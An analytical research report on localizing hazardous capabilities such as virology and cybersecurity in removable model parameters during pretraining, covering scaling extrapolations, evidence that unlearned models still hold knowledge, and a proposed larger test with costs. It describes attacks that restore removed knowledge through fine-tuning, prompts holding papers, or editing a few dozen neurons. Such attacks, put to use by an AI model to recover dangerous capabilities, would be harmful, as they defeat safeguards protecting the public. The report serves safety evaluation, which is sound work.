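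Setting a parameter's gradient to zero doesn't necessarily stop the parameter from changing, because common optimizers carry over some movement from earlier steps. Roland and colleagues therefore used one optimizer for the general parameters and a separate one for each module.

Ward and colleagues doubled the adapter's gradients on flagged attempts. Their optimizer, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which would have cancelled the doubling, so they had to modify how Adam makes that estimate.

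The training program also has to keep track of which label belongs to which text. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence. Ghosal and colleagues had to stop attention from passing information between documents in the same sequence, because each document had its own set of active neurons. A developer using GRAM would have to sort documents by label before packing them, or route individual tokens.

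The evidence on instruction tuning comes from converted models. In the fine-tuning test in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, cybersecurity scores stayed fairly low in all three models. In biology, Gemma 4's score rose from 33.6% to 41.3%, but Intern-S2's rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, regaining nearly half of what it had lost.

The largest reinforcement learning test, by Ward and colleagues, used adapters on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. They report that their method often does worse at the intended task than penalizing detected cheating. One possible reason is that the removable adapter also learns skills useful for the task, which the developer then deletes along with the cheating. The same could happen to a virology module that stayed on during later training and picked up some general skill in reading scientific papers.

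| Setting | Largest published test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a dense model | 5 billion parameters, by Roland and colleagues | Anything larger |
| Pretraining a mixture of experts | None | Whether a router can learn the separation from the start |
| Training with the model split across many processors | None described | Idle processors and the grouping of text |
| Instruction tuning | 35 billion parameters, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* | A model localized during pretraining |
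| Reinforcement learning | 8 billion parameters, by Ward and colleagues | A model localized during pretraining |

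## How well small training runs predict large ones

Nobody has localized a capability while pretraining a model with more than 5 billion parameters, so every claim about localization in a frontier model is an extrapolation. Developers routinely extrapolate from small runs to large ones. They can't repeat a frontier run for each decision, so they choose its data and settings with much smaller runs and hope the choices still hold. How often those choices hold gives a rough idea of how far to trust the localization trends.

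### Picking the better dataset

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic check, *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Some collections were the same corpus with one kind of text removed, such as code or Reddit posts, so choosing between them is fairly close to deciding what data to filter out.

The collections form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

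decision accuracy = pairs with the right winner / all pairs

Results from models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the compute of the large ones, correctly predicted the better of two collections roughly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mistakes probably mattered little, because two collections can be almost equally good. Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on most tests could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

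Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods that fit a curve through results at several sizes, and none led to better decisions than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute. This is a little disappointing, because the trends for different collections often crossed. A fitted curve can in principle predict a crossing, which a ranking at one size can't, but these curves didn't do so reliably enough to improve the decisions.

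Some tests were also far more predictable than others. Small models could predict how the collections would rank on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, no smaller model predicted the ranking much better than chance.

Localization is harder to predict from small runs. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters multiplied compute by about 45, but going from the largest GRAM run to a frontier run would multiply it by more than 30,000. A developer also needs to know how capable a restricted model would still be in virology, and a correct ranking of two methods doesn't show that.

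### Settings that did not carry over

The oversampling that inflated the largest GRAM model's virology score was a small-scale choice that went wrong in a larger model. It was meant to offset a software weakness. Roland and colleagues say this weakness does more harm when the program combines more micro-batches into each update, and it combines the most for the largest models. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have underestimated the problem.

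The GRAM series also depends on extrapolation. The researchers searched for the best learning rate and batch size at four sizes, from 50 to 400 million parameters, and used power laws to set them for the larger models. Their formula gives a batch of about 2,750 sequences at 5 billion parameters, compared with about 2,000 from an earlier published formula. They tuned these settings on ordinary models and used them for every method.

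A poor setting would probably hurt all the methods about equally, including the full model used as the reference. But GRAM might work best with different settings from an ordinary model, and nobody has checked whether any such difference grows with model size.

### From loss to ability

All the scores in the GRAM series come from loss. Roland and colleagues describe loss as a strong predictor of performance on tasks that may not give the whole picture. Researchers often make the prediction in two steps, first from compute C to loss L and then from loss to accuracy:

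L(C) = A / C^α + E
accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and the other constants come from fitting the curves to data. The second curve is S-shaped. Accuracy stays at chance while the loss is high, climbs steeply once the loss gets near L₀, and then levels off. If all the tested models score at chance, their scores give almost no information about where the climb will begin. The localized models mostly score at chance on tests of hazardous biology.

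Loss also doesn't capture much of what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. He also points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

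| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss and only the third-highest score. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are invisible in the loss.

A restricted model's virology loss at the end of pretraining doesn't limit what the model could do after reinforcement learning. That training can't supply facts that appear nowhere in its tasks, but it can make the model much better at reasoning from the biology it still has.

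### How a smooth trend can hide a threshold

Suppose a laboratory protocol has 30 steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. In this invented example, a small change in the model's average loss can accompany a large change in its chance of completing the whole protocol correctly.

| Probability of each step | Loss per step | Chance that all 30 are right |
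|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 74% |

The loss halves between the first two rows, but the model remains nearly useless for the task. The chance of success more than triples between the last two rows, although the loss falls by only 0.04. If these steps make up 1% of the text on which researchers measure the loss, that drop would lower the published average by 0.0004, far less than the difference between two runs with different seeds.

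Something like this may have happened in mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the loss of the company's base models on a held-out part of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. Groundbreaking mathematical results began when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for that model. Pachocki writes that nobody could predict which capabilities would appear at which loss, and he expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

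In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi accepts the account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, because nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time.

Magnusson and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing scores can produce sudden jumps where a continuous measure improves much more predictably. In the protocol example, the probability of getting each step right could climb quite steadily, and the score would still jump because it counts only complete protocols.

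*DataDecide* offers some support. Its small models could solve almost none of the problems in two programming tests, so their accuracy could not be used to rank the text collections. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a small model gave to the correct solution, their success at predicting which collection would do better at 1 billion parameters rose from about chance to 80%. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests. Those results became predictable only when the researchers also predicted the larger models' probability of the correct solution instead of their accuracy.

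So a continuous measure can give early warning of some skills but not others. A jump in the all-or-nothing score can still be dangerous. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs a protocol that works from beginning to end, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure for that purpose.

### Extending the GRAM trend a hundredfold

Roland and colleagues say they have not verified whether their trends continue at frontier scale. The following extrapolation, which is not theirs, estimates the compute ratio GRAM would have on removed domains in a model with 500 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of their largest.

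The ratio fell from 0.704 at 50 million parameters to 0.420 at 5 billion. Assume that it follows a power law, r = A × N^(−b), where r is the ratio and N the number of parameters. Then

b = ln(0.704 / 0.420) / ln(100) ≈ 0.11
r(500 billion) = 0.420 × 100^(−0.11) ≈ 0.25

The decline seems to be slowing, though. A power law through the smallest and largest models overestimates the ratio at all five sizes in between, by up to 0.05. Using only the two largest models, where the ratio fell from 0.434 to 0.420, gives b ≈ 0.036 and a predicted ratio of about 0.36 at 500 billion.

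A curve that levels off fits the series better than the single power law does. One that approaches 0.35 comes within 0.03 of every measured point, and one that approaches 0.40 fits nearly as well. However, if loss falls at a steady but slower rate with filtering, as Rathi and Radford describe for medical text, the series should follow a power law with no floor. Seven points are too few to determine whether there is a floor.

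Under the compute-optimal recipe, a 500-billion-parameter model would train on 10 trillion tokens and take 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The last column gives the size of the ordinary compute-optimal model that this much effective training would produce.

| Assumption | Ratio at 500 billion | Operations that match the ablated model | Ordinary model trained with that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law through 50 million and 5 billion | 0.25 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 250 billion parameters |
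| Power law through 2 billion and 5 billion | 0.36 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 300 billion parameters |
| Curve that levels off at 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 320 billion parameters |

In every case, the restricted model would be far better at the removed domains than any model in the GRAM series, restricted or not. The three assumptions disagree about the ratio but hardly at all about this, and the reason is simple. Compute grows with the square of model size, so

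r × C ∝ N^(2 − b)

Absolute ability would stop growing with model size only if b reached 2, and the two estimates of b are 0.11 and 0.036. Even if the decline were ten times as steep as the higher estimate suggests, a larger restricted model would still be more capable than a smaller one.

The forecasts of the ratio itself are sensitive to small changes in the data. The 2-billion and 5-billion points are single runs, and they differ in training software. If the 5-billion ratio were 0.01 higher, extending the slope between the last two points would give 0.41 at 500 billion, and if it were 0.01 lower, 0.31. A power law through the smallest and largest models gives 0.26 for filtering, slightly worse than the 0.25 it gives for GRAM. There is little reason to expect localization to overtake filtering when labels are perfect, so GRAM's small lead is probably an artifact of the fit.

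The average also includes Lisp, which GRAM had almost entirely removed at 800 million parameters. If Lisp's ratio were zero at 500 billion, the ratios for nuclear physics and cybersecurity would have to average about 0.38 under the first assumption and 0.53 under the second, compared with roughly 0.6 at 5 billion. These figures are more relevant than the overall average to a developer worried about dual-use science. At those ratios, a restricted model would still predict papers on these subjects about as well as a full model does between a third and a half of the way through training.

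### Pretraining sped up in 2026

Extrapolating also assumes that frontier developers train their models roughly as researchers trained the small ones, and training methods have been changing quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the research organization METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 of its models, leaving the company's internal model out of the fit. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

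The exact factor is uncertain. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If the newer tokens hold more text, each is harder to predict, which would make the early decline look shallower than it really was. OpenAI also concedes that it has little held-out data.

The cause of the kink is also disputed. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent the automation of research. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the steep slope after the kink may not last.

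The gap in compute between the GRAM models and recent frontier models is 4.5 to 5.2 orders of magnitude. This understates how far the GRAM results must be extrapolated, because frontier models also benefit from improvements in method.

Improvements that let a model learn more from each token would matter most for localization, because a few missed documents could then teach it more. The earlier toy calculation for leakage gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Suppose again that a fifth of the forget data is unlabelled, and that a new training method lets the model learn five times as much from each token. The table shows the share of the domain's knowledge that remains in the restricted model.

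| Forget data | Localization, old method | Localization, new method | Filtering, old method | Filtering, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce (0.1 units) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Plentiful (10 units) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Localization loses nothing when forget data is plentiful, because the removable block also learns faster and takes the same share of the knowledge. When forget data is scarce, both restricted models end up with about four or five times as much of the knowledge. This case is more worrying because the most dangerous material is probably scarce. An attacker would benefit in the same way, since a fixed sample of papers would restore more of a removed capability.

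It isn't clear how much of the 2026 improvement is of this kind. Larger models, more text and better-chosen text would also lower the loss, and OpenAI's curve doesn't separate their effects.

The compute-optimal recipe may not reflect current practice. Magnusson and colleagues trained their models on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal amount, because they consider this typical. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run for customers. A 5-billion-parameter GRAM model trained this way would train on about 1.2 billion tokens of virology instead of 250 million, with the same number of parameters to store them in.

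More training data could help localization by giving the virology module more labelled text to specialize on, but it could also hurt by giving the general parameters more chances to learn from any forget data that reaches them. The GRAM series can't be used to separate these effects, because model size and training data increased together.

### Cleaner concepts in larger models

One group has varied the two separately for a related property. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports on language models that the company trains to be easier for people to interpret. It labels the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and puts an extra module between the main network and the output layer. The module splits the network's final representation h into three parts:

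h = k + u + ε

Here k holds the labelled concepts, u holds other concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Part of the training objective discourages k and u from holding the same information.

Guide Labs trained models across three orders of magnitude of compute and fitted each of four measures as a function of parameter count and training token count. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and separated them more cleanly from the discovered ones. More training text had less effect on those two measures but brought the learned concepts closer to the meanings of their human labels. Fits that treated parameters and tokens separately explained 62% to 94% of the variation between checkpoints, compared with 49% to 75% for fits that used compute alone.

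The company then compared the forecasts with an 8-billion-parameter model. Three of the four measures were close to the prediction, and separation was better than predicted. This is mildly encouraging for localization, because a trend in how a network organizes knowledge continued into a larger model. However, the developer was evaluating its own product, and the result applies only to models trained with this objective.

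Separation is a much weaker property than removal. In these models, k and u are parts of a representation that one shared network computes. Subtracting the part that stands for a virology concept changes the output but leaves the parameters that computed that part in place. The Guide Labs article describes no relearning test and no deletion of parameters like GRAM's. Someone with a copy of the model might be able to bypass the concept module and train a new output layer on the network beneath it.

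## What a convincing larger test would include

A convincing test would involve training a much larger model from scratch with a capability localized in marked parameters, deleting those parameters, and measuring what the model can still do. Nobody seems to have published a plan for such a test. Some of the requirements come from limitations that researchers reported in their own work, and the table marks the rest as proposals.

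| Requirement | Gap in the evidence | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Several sizes above 5 billion parameters | The GRAM series ends there, with one run of each method at its two largest sizes | Roland and colleagues |
| Predictions fixed before each run | Different curves through the existing points give different forecasts | Proposal |
| Filtering and adapter baselines at equal compute | A high loss can come from general damage | Practice of Roland and colleagues |
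| Labelling errors with a pattern, at every size | The half-labelled test removed labels at random, at one size | Open question in Roland and colleagues; every size is a proposal |
| Rare forget data, and results by domain | Each GRAM domain was 0.25% of the text, and Lisp lowers the average | Proposal |
| Hazardous-knowledge questions and practical tasks | All GRAM results come from loss | Limitation noted by Anthropic |
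| A fixed danger threshold | Compute ratios compare a model only with a full model of its own size | Proposal |
| Relearning budgets that grow with the model | The attack on GRAM stayed at 0.5 million tokens per domain | Proposal |
| Relevant papers in the prompt | Filtered models could use them, and nobody has tried this on a localized model | Test by O'Brien and colleagues |
| A repeat after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | No model localized in pretraining has been through either | Open question in Roland and colleagues |

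### Sizes, repeats and predictions

Reasonable sizes would be 5, 30 and 100 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter model would repeat the largest size in the GRAM series, but with the same training software for every model and without the oversampling that distorted the earlier result. The 100-billion-parameter model would take 400 times as much compute as the largest localization run so far, which is about halfway from that run to a frontier model on a logarithmic scale.

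The existing results are good enough to make predictions that could fail. Extending the three curves used earlier for a 500-billion-parameter model gives these compute ratios, averaged over the same three removed domains and assuming accurate labels:

| Assumption | 30 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law through 50 million and 5 billion | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Power law through 2 billion and 5 billion | 0.39 | 0.38 |
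| Curve that levels off at 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The researchers should publish their forecasts for both filtering and localization before training. Otherwise, they could easily choose a curve afterward that makes any result appear to continue a trend.

Researchers could probably distinguish the first forecast from the last with one run of each method at 100 billion parameters, because removal scores vary little between runs. In the half-labelled test, Roland and colleagues report GRAM's ratio on removed domains as 0.60 ± 0.01, a 90% confidence interval for the mean of three runs. That implies a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.01.

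General-text scores are much noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. Each method would need about 13 runs for a gap of 0.02 between GRAM and filtering to be twice its standard error. That would be too expensive at 100 billion parameters, but at 800 million, all 26 runs together would take 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a single 5-billion-parameter run. Researchers could therefore measure a small loss of general ability in many small models and use the large ones to check that the loss has not become large.

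The baselines should be as strong as possible. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering individual tokens removed far more medical knowledge than filtering documents, so a comparison with document filtering alone would make localization look better than it should. Matching the compute also requires counting what the modules use on general text, which the published GRAM formula leaves out. Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned a complete copy of a filtered model for each domain. This baseline performed about as well as GRAM but required storing five sets of parameters, so it is mainly worth repeating at the smallest size.

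### Errors that resemble a real classifier's

Researchers could imitate a real classifier's blind spots by labelling journal articles on virology but leaving every laboratory protocol and patent unlabelled during training. They would still know the correct labels from the documents' sources. After ablation, they would measure the model's knowledge of the journal articles and of the protocols separately.

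The labeling errors should follow the same pattern at every model size. If the classifier improved along with the models, a falling compute ratio might only reflect better labels. A second localized model, trained with accurate labels, would show how much of any failure comes from the labeling errors.

A domain's rarity matters for the same reason. A domain that makes up 0.25% of the training text would have 5 billion tokens in the 100-billion-parameter run. One a hundred times rarer would have 50 million tokens in that run and only 2.5 million in a 5-billion-parameter run, which may be too few for its module to specialize. A single localized run can include both domains, since each has its own module.

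The test could also include another domain with the same number of tokens at every model size, to separate the effect of a larger model on leakage from the effect of more forget data.

Comparing a rare subject with a common one is a weak test because the subjects differ in more than rarity. The researchers could avoid this problem by inventing several bodies of facts, such as the geography of fictional countries, and writing them up in the same style but in different amounts. Web pages would not contain the invented facts. But invented geography has no connection to general science, so the test would still need to include virology and cybersecurity to show whether real dual-use knowledge can be separated.

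### Why a low score does not prove absence

The WMDP benchmark, which Scale AI helped create, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When it came out in 2024, Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, said in TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe.

Later work has weakened that inference. In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship program published a study of 23 publicly available model checkpoints that had undergone unlearning of cyberattack knowledge after training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the models' accuracy on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions had fallen toward chance while their general performance held up.

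Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

Researchers found two ways a model could fail the test without losing the knowledge. The best-scoring methods made certain neurons 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, and the resulting noise disrupted the model's calculation of the answer. With other methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it at the end. Inc. Russia reports that changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back part of the lost knowledge. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

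None of this is evidence against localization, since all 23 checkpoints came from post-hoc unlearning. Shone and Dunlap suggest separating dangerous information during training as an alternative. They did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. But their results show that a score near chance doesn't prove removal, and ablation could also disrupt a calculation without removing the knowledge. The early gradient-routed virology model was badly damaged until the researchers repaired it with general text.

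Researchers could ask an ablated model the same questions in several ways, including by comparing answer probabilities. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar measure on biology questions, and their strongly filtered model scored at chance. A localized model that has really lost the knowledge should also score at chance, and should still do so after some fine-tuning on general text alone, which would repair damage without teaching any virology.

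### A danger threshold

Chen and colleagues reported that filtering removed a third of their model's advantage over guessing on hazardous questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the remaining two-thirds is dangerous, which a relative score can't show.

Fixing a threshold for success in advance could make a larger test more convincing. For example, the threshold could be that people without specialist training do no better on practical tasks with the restricted model than with a search engine. The tasks could include finding out why a harmless laboratory procedure failed, or breaking into a computer system built for the test. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists would have to choose the tasks, and would probably have to keep some of them secret.

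Multiple-choice questions would still be useful as a quick first check. WMDP's biology part has about 1,200 questions, so a model that guesses would usually score within 2.5 percentage points of 25%. However, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) call the questions a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and they removed sensitive information before publishing them. High scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 got 82% on the biology questions, yet TIME cites research from that period suggesting that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did.

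The restricted model's result is informative only if the full model crosses the threshold. If neither can do the practical tasks, the restricted model passes only because both are too weak. This is a risk at 5 billion parameters and perhaps even at 100 billion. If it happens, the researchers would need easier tasks that the full model can clearly do, drawn from a harmless specialty.

### Attacks on the restricted model

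Roland and colleagues say their relearning attack models a limited adversary, and they expect a stronger adversary to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. A larger test should give the attacker fixed shares of each domain's pretraining tokens, such as 1% and 10%. It should also record how many tokens the attacker needs to recover the capability fully.

At 100 billion parameters, 10% of a 5-billion-token domain is 500 million tokens. One pass over them would take

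6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁶) = 3 × 10²⁰ operations

or 1/4,000 of the pretraining run. Compute would hardly stop such an attacker, though collecting that much specialized text might.

With budgets this large, it is hard to tell whether the attacker has recovered old knowledge or taught the model the subject again. Deeb and Roger designed a test in which the attacker gets some of the facts that the developer tried to remove and uses them to recover others that can't be guessed from the first set. If the other facts return, they must still have been in the parameters. Facts about invented subjects would suit this test because the researchers could make sure that no fact implies another.

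The attacks should also cover parts of the network outside the removable block. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that removed knowledge often comes back partly because unlearning methods overlook the embeddings. GRAM treats the embeddings as general parameters, so half of the forget batches update them and ablation leaves them in place.

The researchers should also repeat the practical tasks with relevant papers in the prompt and apply the same danger threshold. Reading ability that is harmless in a small model could be enough to cross that threshold in a large one.

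The researchers should repeat all of these measurements after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They should try ablating the model before this later training and, in a separate run, after it, because the order could matter. They should leave biology and cybersecurity tasks in the training data, as a developer would for a real product.

### Checking the tools on planted facts

If a search of the ablated model finds no virology knowledge, either the knowledge is gone or the search missed it. Testing the search on a model in which researchers know where some knowledge is stored would help them tell which.

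In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built two such models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training pretrained models on 7.7 billion tokens of general text, texts about invented people, and questions and answers about those people. They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible parameters. Training on a person's phone number or driver's license could update only the parameters of that person's group, while training on general text could update the whole network.

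Knowing which parameters store a fact makes it possible to check whether an unlearning method changes them. Existing methods mostly left those parameters unchanged, and although the models' answers made the methods look successful, attacks could bring the facts back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the correct locations, it erased the facts well and resisted those attacks, which supports the basic idea of localization.

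Researchers running a larger localization test could first try their search tools on LACUNA. If a tool can't find a phone number planted there, its failure to find virology knowledge in an ablated model would provide little reassurance that the knowledge is gone.

LACUNA can't replace the larger test, because it added facts to a model that was already trained, and a phone number is much easier to isolate than the ability to plan an experiment. It does remove one engineering doubt, since its masks work on a model split across many processors.

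### What it would cost

At each size, the design needs five models: a full one, plus a filtered and a localized model with accurate labels and another such pair with faulty labels. Adapters can be added to the filtered models for perhaps a few percent more compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations per run | Runs | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
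| 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 15 | 4.5 × 10²² |
| 30 billion | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The test could include three runs of each model at 5 billion parameters, two at 30 billion and one at 100 billion. Together, these runs would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 7% of a frontier training run that uses 10²⁶ operations, or 1.4% of one that uses 5 × 10²⁶.

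If one processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the pretraining would take 5 million processor-hours and cost about $10 million. Stopping after 30 billion parameters would cut this to about $1.6 million. Staff, failed runs, later training and the practical tasks would add to the cost, and the tasks could be expensive if they involve human participants. A leading developer could easily afford a test that most university groups could not.

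Since many frontier models are mixtures of experts, the sequence should include at least one. For these models, N in the 6ND rule counts only the parameters active on each token. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations to train on 2 trillion tokens, about the same as a dense 30-billion-parameter run. Training both a localized and a filtered version would therefore add only about 3% to the total.

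### What each step could change

Running the sizes in order would let the researchers stop early if the method fails.

| Size | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | With the same faulty labels, localization removes more than filtering, even from the kinds of document that never had labels | On those documents, localization does no better than filtering |
| 30 billion | With accurate labels, localization stays within about 0.02 of filtering on removed domains, before and after later training | The gap reopens, or later training restores more in the localized model |
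| 100 billion | The full model crosses the danger threshold, and the restricted one stays below it under every attack | The restricted model crosses it, whatever its compute ratio |

A failure at 5 billion parameters would remove the main technical reason to prefer localization over filtering, though localization could still save compute for a developer who wants several versions of a model.

If leakage in the domain with a fixed number of tokens were lower at 30 billion parameters than at 5 billion, that would be the first good evidence that model size itself reduces leakage. If leakage fell only in the domains whose token counts grew, the published trend would probably be a result of the extra forget data.

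A failure at 100 billion parameters could have two causes, and the filtered models would help to distinguish them. If the model filtered with accurate labels also crossed the threshold, the models would be learning the dangerous skill from the general data, and better routing wouldn't help. If only the localized model crossed it, the localization method would be the cause.

Even if localization succeeded at 100 billion parameters, current frontier models would use 80 to 400 times as much compute as the test. Success would justify trying localization in a production run, but the model would still need the same tests before release.

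### Positions on readiness

Anthropic had not applied GRAM to any production model as of July 2026, and no other developer seems to have announced using localization in one. In November, Shone and Dunlap suggested that developers isolate dangerous knowledge during training, but they too presented this as a direction for research.

Roland and colleagues, who developed GRAM, write that using it in production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. They also say that no method of capability control is best on every measure. Their concern about complexity is reasonable, given the trouble gradient accumulation caused in their own runs. A developer who already restricts access with classifiers and account checks might well decide that the added risk to an expensive training run isn't worth it.

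That argument is weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't enforce classifiers or account checks after release. In *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, a July 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times (AE Studio credits it to the Wall Street Journal), AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, argues that the United States should build the world's most capable open-weight model and strip out its dangerous capabilities before release. He wants the government to set a standard for whether a removed capability "stays absent under adversarial testing" and guarantee purchases of models that meet it.

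Rosenblatt concedes that no one has yet used GRAM to train a trillion-parameter model and that another technique could replace it. His example of the competition, the Chinese model Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 560 times as many as the largest GRAM model. He also describes the evidence more favorably than the published results justify. He writes that resistance to retraining grew with model size, but an attack of fixed size can't show that. He lists antisemitism as knowledge that GRAM could remove, but it isn't one of the domains in the paper.

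His proposed standard is useful because it applies to the finished model, regardless of method. But "absent" is too strict if taken literally, because even models trained on filtered data keep some ability in the removed subject. A government would have to decide how much is acceptable.

Anthropic's chief executive is more tentative. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In a passage that AE Studio quotes, he says testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions modular training as a method that may be promising.
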